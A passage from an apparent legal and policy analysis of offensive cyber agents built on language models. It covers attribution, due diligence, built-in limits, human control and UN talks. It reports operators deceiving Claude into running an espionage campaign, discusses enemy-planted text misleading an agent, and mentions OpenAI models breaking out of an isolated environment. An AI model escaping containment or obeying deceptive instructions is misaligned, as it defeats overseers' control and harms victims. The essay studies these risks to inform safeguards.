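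Raymond and colleagues, most of whom worked for the US military, show how strongly militaries are motivated to avoid identification. Their framework for limiting the damage from cyber weapons lists attribution to the weapon's maker among the effects to avoid, alongside unintended infection. They also note that very precise targeting limits may give clues to a weapon's origin. Code that acts only on one rare combination of equipment reveals what its makers knew and whom they wanted to harm. The states that take the most care to protect bystanders may therefore be the easiest to identify, which would discourage such care. A general-purpose agent that receives its target in a written instruction may reveal much less.

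### Evidence from model suppliers

Companies that run AI models for customers can see which accounts used a model, what the users asked for and what the model did in response, which earlier investigators could not. Anthropic relied on this evidence when it reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and it carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* adds that Anthropic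 banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies.

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical indicators that other defenders would need to check its account. The objection is reasonable because outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs. The company also has a commercial interest in how people understand the case, since it sells AI for cyber defence as well as the model that the attackers misused. This does not make the account false. Anthropic admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards, and it gave its findings to authorities who could test them against other intelligence.

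The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures the AI's share of the labour and is little guide to responsibility. If people chose the targets and approved the important steps, their small share of the work could include every decision that matters in law. The label "state-sponsored" is not a legal finding. If the operators were Chinese officials, the campaign was China's act under Article 4. If they were contractors, Article 8 would require proof of instructions, direction or effective control, and sponsorship alone might not be enough. A supplier's logs can record an account's activity in great detail, but they will not normally identify who gave the account holder orders.

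Suppliers now produce this kind of evidence regularly. Malpedia, a German library of malware research, lists 37 such group labels for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, compared with one for the report on GTG-1002. But when attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, no supplier has a record of the instructions or can close the account. Investigators must then rely on what the agent left in the victim's network and on the machines it used, much as they did before such models existed.

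Armed forces have their own reasons to run models privately, including easier weapons reviews. But a state that does so removes the only outside party that could observe what its agent did. The main evidence of how the clinic's data was lost would then be the records that reviewers require before approval, and State A would hold all of them.

### The duty of the state whose territory an agent uses

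A victim that cannot prove who launched an agent may still have a claim against the state from whose territory it operated. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It also stated that states have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

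The Tallinn Manual applies this duty of due diligence to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state. Once a state knows of such an operation, it must take feasible measures to end it. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that the duty is binding in cyberspace, while Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom doubt that states have agreed on a binding rule. In 2015 a group of UN experts included a similar commitment among its voluntary norms.

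The duty differs from attribution. Haataja notes that a state does not adopt an operation as its own merely by failing to stop it. If hackers ran an open-weight agent on rented servers in State C, State C would not be responsible for the attack itself, but it could be responsible for ignoring a credible warning and leaving the servers running. The duty is useful against agents because the victim does not have to show who wrote the instructions or whether anyone intended the result.

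The main limit is what State C knows about the agent. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks for future harm. Even after a warning, the agent may finish its work or move to another country before State C can act. A commercial supplier can shorten the delay, as Anthropic did by closing accounts and informing governments. With an open-weight model, State C may first learn of the agent from the victim, who then needs enough technical evidence to identify the machines to shut down.

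## Limits written into the software

The rules on responsibility apply after an agent has acted, and a warning to State C may come too late to prevent the damage. Developers can intervene earlier by building in operational constraints, which are limits on the agent's targets, duration, spread or effects. The duty to take precautions may require such limits where they are feasible and would reduce civilian harm. Commanders also have reason to want them, because they can use a precise tool where they would have to rule out a cruder one.

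People have long disagreed about whether these limits work. In *A methodology for cyber operations targeting and control of collateral damage*, Fanelli and Conti (2012) challenged the conventional wisdom that confining a cyber operation to specific places and groups is extremely difficult, if not impossible. A year later, they published a fuller framework with Raymond and another colleague. For that paper, the four surveyed 18 malicious programs from 1982 to 2012 and classified the limits they found. They intended the result as a guide for developers and a standard by which outsiders could judge a weapon.

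Some of the measures in the framework hide a weapon or its makers, which does not protect civilians. The rest confirm the target, restrict how far the software spreads, make it expire, make it wait for permission, or shut it down.

### Passive, active and hybrid control

Raymond and colleagues distinguish limits by who or what applies them. Under passive control, the software observes its surroundings and follows built-in logic, for instance by doing nothing unless it finds particular equipment. Under active control, an outside decision-maker tells it what to do. Hybrid control combines the two, so the software might check a system first and contact its operators only if the system meets the built-in criteria.

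Passive limits work without a connection, but they check only for conditions the developers anticipated. Active limits let a commander use information from outside the network, such as news that an offensive has been cancelled, but they need a working connection. A hybrid limit protects civilians only if the agent treats no reply as a refusal.

The framework's active controls include a counter that stops software from spreading after a fixed number of copies, but a counter inside the code is passive by the paper's own definition. The difference matters because a commander can change an active limit during an operation but may have no way to change a passive one.

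The framework also groups limits into five "planes". Fanelli and Conti proposed four of them in 2012, and the later paper added geography. The table gives a typical limit on each plane and the main reason that limit may fail.

| Plane | What it covers | A typical limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic | The target's location and physical surroundings | Someone must be near the target to introduce the software | That person may not control where the software goes next |
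| Physical | Hardware and attached equipment | The software acts only if it finds certain equipment | Developers must know the equipment in advance |
| Logical | Operating systems, applications and network communications | The software acts only on certain programs, or only before a certain date | Civilians often use the same products as armed forces |
| Cyber persona | Accounts and other digital identities | The software acts only on systems that a particular organisation uses | One person may have many accounts, and several people may share one |
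| Supervisory | The people and systems in command | The software starts, changes course or stops on their order | The order must reach the software |

Limits on one plane can exclude systems that limits on another would wrongly match. In the example of State B's supply database, a check for the right database program would match systems at many civilian companies. Adding a check for the army's accounts would exclude most of them, and a check on the hardware might single out one machine. But none of these checks would reveal that the machine also held the clinic's records unless someone had told the agent to look for them.

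The survey by Raymond and colleagues supports the claim that developers can write limits meant to confine a cyber weapon to specific systems and organisations. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that developers can craft the weapon carefully enough to affect only those targets. Much of the software they surveyed came from criminals or hobbyists who were not trying to obey the law of armed conflict. For example, the first version of Conficker, a 2008 worm, spared computers with Ukrainian keyboard settings, presumably for its makers' own benefit. The survey also did not measure how often the limits worked, and its two most instructive cases, the Morris worm and Stuxnet, both include limits that failed.

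### Failures to restrict spread

Robert Tappan Morris released the first well-known computer worm in November 1988. It could infect only two families of computer running particular versions of Unix. It also checked whether a machine already had a copy, to limit each machine to one. To make the worm hard to eradicate, however, Morris programmed it to skip this check at random one time in seven, so a machine it reached 70 times would have received about ten extra copies. He had underestimated how fast the worm would spread and had not tested it fully. The copies overwhelmed their hosts and degraded much of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet.

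The limit failed largely because its author had deliberately weakened it. Military developers face the same temptation, since a limit that helps an agent's owner stop it may also help the enemy do so.

The 1999 Melissa virus shows a different problem, which is that a limit on each copy does little to limit the total. Each copy sent itself to only 50 entries in the victim's address book. If every recipient's computer had done the same, and no address had appeared twice, the third round alone would have reached 125,000 addresses (50 × 50 × 50). The same problem applies to an agent that can start other agents, each with its own allowance of time or targets, so its operators would need a single limit for the whole group.

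Software can also cause harm just by spreading, even without destructive code. *On Critical Infrastructure Protection and International Agreements* (2011) describes how the Slammer worm disrupted critical functions it was not aimed at. Slammer copied itself to as many internet hosts as it could, as fast as it could, and overloaded the routers that direct traffic. Checking the final target would not have helped, because the copying itself caused the harm.

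A good purpose does not solve this problem either. The virus researcher Fred Cohen made a case for benevolent viruses in the 1980s. The 2003 worm Welchia tried to remove another worm, Blaster, and repair the computers it entered, and it had an end date of 1 January 2004. But it changed other people's computers without their consent, and its makers could not have tested it on all of them. *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (Cobb and Lee, 2014) assesses "righteous malware" against the established objections to good viruses. Those objections are strong for software that copies itself across the internet, but much weaker for a tool that an operator places in a single system.

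For this reason, the framework's strictest remedy is to ban all self-copying. Raymond and colleagues acknowledge that this makes an operation less reliable. A ban would also have seriously hindered the attack on Natanz, whose control network had no direct connection to the internet.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet had much tighter limits than the earlier worms. Before installing itself, it checked the version of Windows and looked for an existing copy. It also checked the date and would not install after 24 June 2012. Its destructive component acted only on certain Siemens industrial controllers attached to frequency converters, which regulate the speed of motors. The converters had to be made by one of two companies, one in Iran and the other in Finland, and be present in particular numbers.

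Stuxnet had two other limits, but neither worked. It should have deleted itself from a USB drive after three infections and deleted itself entirely after 21 days. The worm left Natanz on USB drives and on infected computers that people moved to other networks. By the time researchers discovered it in 2010, it had reached several countries, and its end date was still more than a year away.

The target check worked, so the worm was inert on machines that did not match the description, although their owners still had to pay to remove it. The most important limit was thus the one closest to the damaging action, and it worked even after the worm had spread to places its makers did not want it. This is the best historical evidence for passive limits, but it comes from a single weapon with an unusually distinctive target.

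Stuxnet was not part of a recognised armed conflict, and experts disagree about whether the operation itself could have triggered the law of armed conflict. On the public evidence, some legal scholars think that in a war it would probably have satisfied the targeting rules of distinction and proportionality, because its makers chose the target in advance and the code acted only on that target. They also consider its end date and target check consistent with the duty to take precautions.

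There is a strong case that Stuxnet was proportionate, since its makers could expect little physical harm to civilians. Its compliance with the principle of distinction is less certain because that depends on whether Natanz was a military objective. Iran described its enrichment programme as civilian. An object's intended future use can make it a military objective, but an attacker would need evidence of that intention. The checks in the software could identify the right centrifuges but could not establish that they were a lawful target.

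Nobody outside the operation knows how its makers tested the code, so it is also unclear whether they took enough precautions. If an ordinary test would have shown that the 21-day limit did not work, it is hard to argue that they did everything feasible. They also chose a means of attack that copied itself, although they may have had no other way to reach the plant.

The argument that Stuxnet could lawfully have run without live human control depends on its target having no connection to civilian infrastructure. The Natanz network seemed isolated, but people carried computers and drives in and out. Planners who rely on a network's isolation therefore have to count its staff and contractors as connections.

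### Later proposals

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, addressed those talks with a report on who should exercise control over such weapons, over what, when and how. In a separate work, Perez argues that some of the limits proposed in this debate extend easily to cyber agents. Perez's limits cover four matters:

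- the tasks that the agent receives
- the environment in which it works, for example through a profile of permitted targets
- the parameters of its use, such as when it must deactivate and how it fails safely
- its means of interaction, including a way to abort the task and a cap on what it may learn by itself

Limits on task and duration transfer easily from armed drones to cyber agents, but limits on the environment are harder to adapt. A navy can confine a drone to a fixed stretch of sea, but a data centre operator can move a customer's files to another country overnight. An agent that stays on its approved machines may then find different data on them, and one that follows the data may cross a border.

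Limits on learning also need rethinking for language-model agents. A developer can freeze the model's parameters during a mission, but the agent still keeps a working record of what it has read and tried, and uses it to choose the next step. Its behaviour on the tenth day may therefore differ from its behaviour on the first, even though it still runs the model that the reviewers approved.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *Handle with Care*, proposed further limits as part of a state's duty of due diligence. They wrote about AI in general rather than cyber agents, and completed their chapter in 2021, before language-model agents were in common use. Developers could:

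- make the system deactivate after a set time, or when a critical safety feature degrades
- let human operators take over or override it safely
- train it to give priority to especially reliable data
- require a minimum level of accuracy before it makes a decision and acts on it

A minimum accuracy requirement suits a system that repeatedly answers one well-defined question, such as whether a machine is a particular kind of controller, because testers can count its errors. An agent that plans its own route makes many different decisions, and small error rates accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 82 per cent. Not every mistake would harm civilians, and an agent may correct some of its own, but a threshold for recognising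 targets still does not set a minimum accuracy for the whole operation.

Developers cannot treat the model's stated confidence as a measure of its accuracy. They would have to test how often the agent is right when it reports being 98 per cent sure, on networks similar to the real target. In a war, the enemy also has strong reasons to make its network different from the test networks.

Coco and Dias also think that value judgements are best left to people. A developer can write a rule that stops an agent after 48 hours, but not an equally exact one that stops it when civilian harm becomes excessive.

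### External limits and instructions to the model

The limits in Stuxnet were code, including a check that stopped the software from installing after a set date. The operator of a language-model agent can express a similar limit as a sentence, such as "do not act after Friday". The model processes that sentence together with the goal, the results of earlier steps and any text the agent has found in the enemy's network. The resulting action usually follows the instruction, but is not guaranteed to.

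Suppose State A's operator tells the agent not to touch medical systems. If the agent reaches a wholesaler's machine that holds the clinic's prescriptions, the model has to decide whether this is a medical system and whether copying a file counts as touching it. State B may also have planted text that the model could mistake for an order from State A. A more capable model would probably handle most of these problems better, but State A would still be relying on the model's interpretation.

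An external limit uses a separate program, so it does not depend on the model's interpretation. The program compares each proposed action with a fixed rule and blocks anything outside it, regardless of the model's stated reasons. If State A has approved three machines, the program blocks any action on a fourth. This check requires no knowledge of medicine or the law. The approved list may be out of date or the program may contain a fault, but engineers can inspect and test a short list of rules far more thoroughly than they can a trained model.

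External enforcement is suitable for anything that people can count or list, including approved machines, elapsed time, the number of agents running and the types of action allowed. Instructions are still useful for judgements that can't be reduced to a list, such as recognising that a supposedly military machine seems to be doing civilian work. In those cases the safest instruction is to stop and ask, since an unnecessary pause normally does less harm than a mistaken attack.

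Coco and Dias suggest that states avoid machine learning for systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and perhaps return to rule-based software, which programmers can understand and verify more easily. Building a whole cyber agent this way would remove the flexibility that makes language models attractive to armed forces. A reasonable compromise is to let the model search and plan, while ordinary code controls where it may go and what it may damage.

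Each of the five purposes of control survives the move to language models, but some need a different form:

- **Confirming the target.** A fixed check before any damaging action carries over well if the planners know exactly what the target looks like. If they can describe it only in words, the check becomes another matter of interpretation.
- **Restricting spread.** A ban on self-copying is no longer enough, because an agent can affect a new system without leaving a copy there. The limit has to cover every system that the agent reaches.
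- **Expiring.** A time limit carries over well if a clock outside the model enforces it and also stops any other agents or programs that the agent has started.
- **Awaiting permission.** A barrier outside the model can hold back an action until a person approves it, provided that the agent can contact that person.
- **Shutting down.** The operators of Flame, the spy program, could send an order that removed it from an infected machine. Such an order works only on copies that can still receive it, and a language-model agent may have left separate programs elsewhere.

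Where the model runs affects how far operators can enforce these limits. If it runs on State A's servers and sends commands into State B's network, every command can pass through a checkpoint that State A controls. Losing the connection then stops new commands, although programs already inside the network may keep running. If State A instead sends the whole agent into a closed network, the checkpoint has to be sent with it and will run on the enemy's computers, where it may have to rely on their clocks and records. External enforcement is therefore weakest in closed military networks, where an agent has the most reason to act alone.

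Offensive agents are also harder to contain with external barriers, because developers select and train them for their ability to get past barriers. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside companies even though OpenAI had tried to confine them to an isolated environment. An external limit is still much better than an instruction alone, but its designers have to assume that the agent may find a flaw in it.

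A stronger safeguard is to leave out any capacity that the mission does not require. An agent that only has to find the database does not need a tool that deletes files. Omitting that tool would largely prevent a fixed program from deleting them. A language-model agent may be able to write a replacement, so its operators would also have to prevent it from running code they had not approved.

### Dependence on intelligence

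Raymond and colleagues warned that developers can control a cyber weapon only as well as their knowledge of the target allows. Stuxnet's makers could write a narrow target check because they knew what equipment Natanz used and roughly how it was arranged. Planners with only a general description of a target must either write a looser check, which may match civilian systems, or give up the attack.

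Narrow limits also reduce the chance of success. If State B replaces one piece of equipment, an agent with a very exact target check may do nothing. That is the right result for civilians, but a commander who has waited months for the operation may ask for a broader check next time. The developers then need the authority to refuse, or at least to send the changed agent back for legal review.

Even accurate technical intelligence goes out of date. If the food wholesaler has taken over State B's supply database, the hardware and software may be unchanged, so the agent should also check for signs of current military use and have an early expiry date.

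An expiry date cannot undo damage, however. If the agent deletes the clinic's records in its first hour, a two-day limit does not protect them. A sudden stop can also cause harm, for example by leaving a shared database half altered. Developers therefore need to plan how the agent will stop as well as when.

State A could also limit the kind of damage the agent can do. If the agent can block access to the database but not erase it, State A may be able to restore the service after a mistake. This limit would help even if the target check failed before the expiry date.

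## Machine-readable orders and human control during an operation

A limit fixed before launch cannot reflect later events, such as State A's decision to call off its offensive. Commanders can prepare for this by writing orders that software can check during the operation, or by having a person approve or stop the agent's actions. But waiting for a person's judgment slows the agent, and armed forces want agents partly because they act faster than people can.

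### Speed and the commander's judgement

For a 2010 doctoral dissertation, the US naval officer Daryl Caudle surveyed 21 officers with experience of cyber operations. All had served on the Joint Staff, which supports America's most senior military officer. They averaged 22 years in uniform but just over one year making decisions in cyber warfare. In 2013 Jody Prescott, of West Point's Center for the Rule of Law, used the survey to consider how a commander could stay responsible for decisions that software makes in fractions of a second.

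The officers were often unsure who had the authority to respond to an attack and which enemy actions justified a response. They found it hard to tell military targets from civilian ones. Their rules of engagement, the state's orders on when and how its forces may act, seemed to them "nascent and generally untested", with no practical definition of a hostile act in cyberspace. They also thought the certainty they needed about an attacker's identity was unrealistically high. Worry about unintended effects slowed their decisions further.

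These opinions are old and come from a small group at one headquarters. Even so, much of the delay the officers described came from unclear rules and lines of authority. Faster software would not fix these problems, since a developer cannot, for example, encode a definition of a hostile act until the armed force has settled on one.

Prescott considered several ways to give commanders more time. Intelligence from decoy systems that attract intruders, or from surveillance inside an adversary's networks, could warn them earlier. But adversaries adapt, and one that discovered the surveillance might take it for a hostile act and respond with force. A headquarters could also keep several commanders on duty, each with technical, political and legal advisers who regularly train with them. Operations likely to cause more incidental damage would go to more senior commanders. Prescott thought this might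 save minutes, which could be too little in a fast exchange. Computer displays suited to each commander's way of solving problems might also save too little time. Direct brain-computer links raised ethical problems and could let an enemy target the commander through the machine.

The remaining option was decision software that embeds the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Under Prescott's scheme, a commander would have to approve any operation that could reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects, or that came close to a preset limit on harm to important computer systems. The software could act alone, under approved default settings, if the effects would stay inside computer networks.

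This division of work relies on the software's own forecast to identify which operations need a commander's decision. The loss of the clinic's records would begin as a purely digital effect and harm patients later. Prescott wanted the software to account for such indirect effects, but a system that missed one would also fail to alert the commander. The scheme also assumed that the law of armed conflict would not apply to most purely digital effects. Governments that count disabling systems or destroying data as an "attack" would not accept that assumption today.

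Some operations are less urgent. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that individual cyber actions often happen at network speed, but whole operations are slower because people have to settle complex practical and strategic questions. Operations that begin with a long intrusion can take months or years to prepare, as the Australian defence scientists Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in *Cyber C2*. State A expects its agent to search for up to ten days, so it can spare an hour for a commander and a lawyer to consider the final step. Tiered command would suit this kind of attack well, though it may be too slow for automated defence. Lohn warns, however, that organisations may delegate such decisions to AI more out of fear of a rival's AI than because the technology has improved.

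### Arkin's ethical governor

Prescott's model for decision software came from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed a way to make armed robots follow the law. Arkin's design separates the function that proposes an action from the functions that check it. It has four safeguards:

1. Behaviour controls let the robot propose only responses that are consistent with the law and the rules of engagement.
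2. An "ethical governor" evaluates each proposed lethal response before the robot carries it out.
3. An "ethical adaptor" monitors the response and calls a ceasefire if it exceeds set thresholds.
4. A "responsibility advisor" obtains the commander's permission for the mission and lets the commander override the robot's decisions.

The law takes priority, so the robot could not take an action that its rules of engagement permitted but the law prohibited. Arkin would also require information of a certain quality, such as agreement among several sensors, before the robot could fire and throughout the engagement. State A could similarly require its agent to find both recent army accounts and recent army records before it touched the database.

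Critics object that software cannot assess proportionality, because the assessment depends on context and people often must make it with incomplete information. Arkin responds by keeping the software away from hard cases. Programmers set cautious, measurable criteria, and the robot can act by itself only if it meets them. The commander decides everything else. Prescott agreed that software did not need to measure moral differences between possible responses, and doubted that it could.

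This answer works when the agent can simply refuse instead of weighing harm. An agent that must stop whenever it finds a medical system does not have to weigh patients against ammunition. But it still has to recognise the medical system, and someone has to decide which cases are hard. If a nearby hospital closed after the commander had approved an interruption to the clinic, the case would become hard, but the governor would receive no sign of the change and would let the attack proceed. Arkin's design can therefore enforce a proportionality judgement that a person has already made, but it cannot reliably detect when that judgement needs revision.

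A strict governor might also refuse almost every action in a network that carries mixed civilian and military traffic, and commanders would then press the developers to loosen it. The fourth safeguard also transfers poorly to cyber operations. Live drone video gives commanders and their legal advisers an understandable view of the target, but a cyber commander has no such view and may depend on the agent's own description of what it has found.

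### Intent and authority in machine-readable form

A governor needs an order to enforce. In *Cyber C2* (command and control), Salmond and colleagues propose giving that order directly to software agents. Each agent would be responsible for a bounded part of cyberspace. The commander's intent and the scope of the agent's authority would be expressed in a form that a machine can interpret, such as a goal or a structured set of tasks. The agent would then plan and carry out operations within that authority, exchanging information and resolving conflicts with other agents.

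The form of the order determines how much freedom the agent has. An imperative order lists what to do, such as blocking three named accounts at six o'clock. A declarative order describes a result, such as keeping State B's army out of its supply database until Saturday, and leaves the method to the agent. Salmond and colleagues associate imperative orders with automated operations and declarative orders with autonomous ones. Human subordinates already receive declarative orders under "mission command", in which a superior states the result, the resources and the constraints but not the method. A good officer fills the gaps in such an order by considering why the superior wants the result. State A's agent, however, might satisfy the wording of its order by disabling the whole data centre, unless the scope of authority rules that out.

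Scope is difficult to define because a local commander normally has authority over a particular area for a particular mission, but a small change to a network can affect other countries or last for years. Armed forces can reserve every decision for senior headquarters, but Salmond and colleagues argue that those headquarters could not then understand enough of cyberspace to support more than a limited set of strategic operations. Machine-readable authority would let a headquarters delegate more while keeping firm limits, provided that it knew where to set them.

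The proposal has the agent monitor whether its own operation is consistent with the order. This is a weakness because an agent that misread the goal when planning could misread it again when checking. Arkin's separation of proposing from checking is safer. A separate program could check each step against the approved machines and actions, but it could not determine whether the plan still served the commander's purpose, so a person would have to review that.

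The least developed part of the scheme is what that person would see. Salmond and colleagues write that the interaction between people and agents "must also be clearly defined", but they don't define it. At a minimum, a commander should see the coded order as the software will apply it, because a mistake in translation could change the agent's authority without anyone noticing. During the operation, the commander would also need to know which facts had changed since approval and how the agent had learned of them. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised designers for treating such needs as a display problem, writing that "a display cannot compensate for a lack of sensing".

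A coded order would at least leave a clear record. British doctrine from 2011 on unmanned aircraft places responsibility on the last person to authorise a specific activity, and a log can show who that was and what they approved. The doctrine assumes the system will behave predictably after the order, which becomes less certain the longer it runs alone. Salmond and colleagues suggest that armed forces may have to delegate "responsibility" to machines as well as authority. An agent can be responsible for a task in the sense of being assigned it, but under existing law the state using the agent remains answerable for the result.

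*Cyber C2* is a conceptual paper that sets out to diagnose the problem and leaves solutions to later work. It makes a good case that agents need explicit limits on their authority, but it does not test whether software can apply a machine-readable order correctly in a hostile network.

### When operators cannot reach the agent

Active controls rely on an outside decision-maker, so they fail if messages cannot get through. A NATO research group that began work in 2016 treated such communication failures as a normal condition of war. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out a general design for software that defends military computers. Guarino, whose definition of an agent dates from 2013, co-wrote it.

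The agent runs on the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone that enemy malware may already have entered. Its design allows a remote controller to observe it fully, redirect it, change its actions and update its software. Such control is "often impossible", however, because the enemy may be jamming communications or the crew may be keeping radio silence. The crew is also unlikely to have the time or skill to fight the malware, and a drone has no crew. The agent therefore has to be able to perform most or all of its actions alone.

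The design allows the remote controller to be either a person or an automated command system, so a working connection does not guarantee human control. On request, the agent must send data that helps the controller judge whether the agent is trustworthy. This is a useful check against a compromised agent, but it also requires a connection.

The rules of engagement also allow the agent to delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, and only after assessing the risks and benefits. It may copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional and well-specified circumstances. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent might still disable important friendly software or delete important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

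In the paper's main example, malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment. The agents warn a command centre, isolate the affected systems and start a recovery, and a maintenance team is nearby to investigate. The paper also plans for harder conditions. It acknowledges that an attack could happen during a mission, when the agents might have to recover the vehicle with very little human help.

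Even then, a defensive agent's mistakes mainly harm the force that chose to use it, whereas mistakes by State A's offensive agent would harm State B's clinic. The offensive agent may also have a worse connection, since every message could reveal it to State B's defenders. NATO's reasons for letting a defensive agent continue alone therefore do not justify giving an offensive agent the same freedom.

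### Degrees of human control

People can control an agent to different degrees, and one operation can combine them. Under the closest control, sometimes called having a person "in the loop", a person approves each action before the agent takes it. Under supervision ("on the loop"), the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under advance control ("out of the loop"), people set the target and limits before launch, and nobody intervenes afterwards. These labels can mislead because they don't indicate whether a person understands what they are approving or how narrow the agent's orders are.

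Supporters of the due diligence reading of the law treat live human control as a precaution. They would want closer control for an agent that adapts through AI than for a fixed program, for an unplanned response to an attack than for an operation against a target that a commander has already validated, and for a changing network than for a static one. They count live control as a precaution only where it would reduce the risk of harm, since an operator who cannot understand or stop the agent does not protect civilians.

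### The change of language at the United Nations

Diplomats in UN talks on autonomous weapons have argued over how much human control is necessary. At the first expert meeting, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control". It initially meant a single standard that people would have to meet at all times and for every attack. The term became popular, but it was hard to apply to weapons with very different abilities and uses. As an article in Just Security points out, it also doesn't specify who must exercise control, when, or within what limits.

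By November 2024, the expert group's draft text included a ban on using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), includes the same concept with the two nouns reversed, directly after the duty to follow the targeting rules. ThePrint reported that the measure was meant to ensure that weapons able to select and engage targets without human intervention would comply with the law.

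The newer term allows the necessary control to vary but does not settle whether control before launch can be enough. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the chair put this question to delegates. If control before launch can be enough, a commander who validates the target and sets firm limits may have exercised enough control over an agent that then loses contact. Otherwise, most such agents would not meet the requirement. Human Rights Watch (2025), a long-standing supporter of meaningful human control, welcomed the chair's examination of what it called a "related concept".

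The United States has opposed both formulas. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that existing law does not require the stricter standards and that they could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. The wording would matter for cyber agents because a commander can take great care before launch and still have no means of stopping the agent afterwards. The agent's use could then meet the American standard without anyone controlling it in the ordinary sense.

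The expert group's chair told a UN preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Governments still interpret the report's language differently. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that the report's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that an arms conference in November failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

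The older term is still in use. The ICRC used it that month in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. China has also maintained that autonomous weapons must remain under such control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. Because delegates largely avoided discussing autonomous cyber weapons, both terms apply to cyber agents mainly by analogy.

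### How each degree of control can fail

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's assessment without properly questioning it, is a particular danger when a person has to approve every action. If State A's agent proposed one action a minute for ten days, its operators would face 14,400 requests. They would probably approve most of them by habit, and the record would show their consent even though they had exercised little judgement. It would be better to ask for approval only when an action could cause harm or take the agent outside its approved network. The operators should also see evidence that did not come from the agent, such as recent intelligence on whether the army still uses the database.

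By contrast, nothing forces a supervisor to make a decision, so the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps after days without a problem. Advocates of decision software see an advantage in the possibility that one person might oversee several systems at once, but this would leave less attention for each. Too much information can be as harmful as too little if routine messages hide the important change. Advance control avoids these problems during the operation, but automation bias can still affect the planning. If planners accept a software-generated map of State B's network without checking it, they may build its errors into every limit.

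Losing the communications link affects the three degrees of human control differently. An agent that needs approval must wait, which protects civilians but may ruin the operation. Supervision can fail without anyone noticing, because the agent may continue after the supervisor has lost the power to stop it. State A could prevent this by making the agent's authority lapse unless the supervisor regularly renews it. But State B's defenders could detect the renewal messages, so commanders would be tempted to send them less often, which would give the agent more time to act on outdated orders. Advance control is unaffected only because nobody could have intervened during the operation anyway.

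An agent's speed weakens supervision more than it weakens other forms of control. A supervisor can prevent harm only by noticing the problem, deciding what to do and sending the order before the harm is done. If that takes 90 seconds and the agent can delete the clinic's records in five, the supervisor cannot stop the deletion, but may still be able to stop the agent's next action. Requiring approval before the deletion solves the problem, since the agent cannot act until a person has decided. Approval usually adds a delay that the commander of a planned attack can accept.

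Supporters of the due diligence reading would require live human control at all times when a defensive agent responds to an unplanned attack, because nobody has validated the target beforehand. But these operations are also the most likely to move faster than a person can follow. If a person cannot exercise control in time, this reading implies that the agent should not strike back on its own. It could still block traffic and isolate machines on its own side, within limits people set in advance. Any action inside another state's network would have to wait for a person's approval, even if the attacker escaped in the meantime.

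## Constraints set by governments, model suppliers and international agreements

An agent's actions in another state's network will need human approval only if someone with authority requires it. A defence ministry can require it for its own forces, a legislature can do so by law, and a company can do so for customers who use its models. States can also agree on limits among themselves. Most existing measures bind someone, but the organisation that wants to use an agent often enforces the limit itself.

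| Measure | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The US Defense Department, but not for cyber capabilities | The department's own leaders |
| Pentagon Instruction 3600.03 on testing cyber tools | US forces that make or use such tools under military authority | The armed services and senior commanders, who can waive some tests |
| White House memorandum on private cyber operations | Companies that take part | The federal government, which approves each operation |
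| Suppliers' usage policies | Customers, by contract | The supplier, which can close accounts |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the EU, but not for purely military systems | The European Commission, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| 2026 UN report on autonomous weapons | Nobody | Nobody |
| UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace | Nobody, because they are voluntary | Nobody, though other states can protest |
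| Duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict | Every state | Other states and, occasionally, international courts |

### The Pentagon's rules for weapons and cyber tools

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive's definition covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

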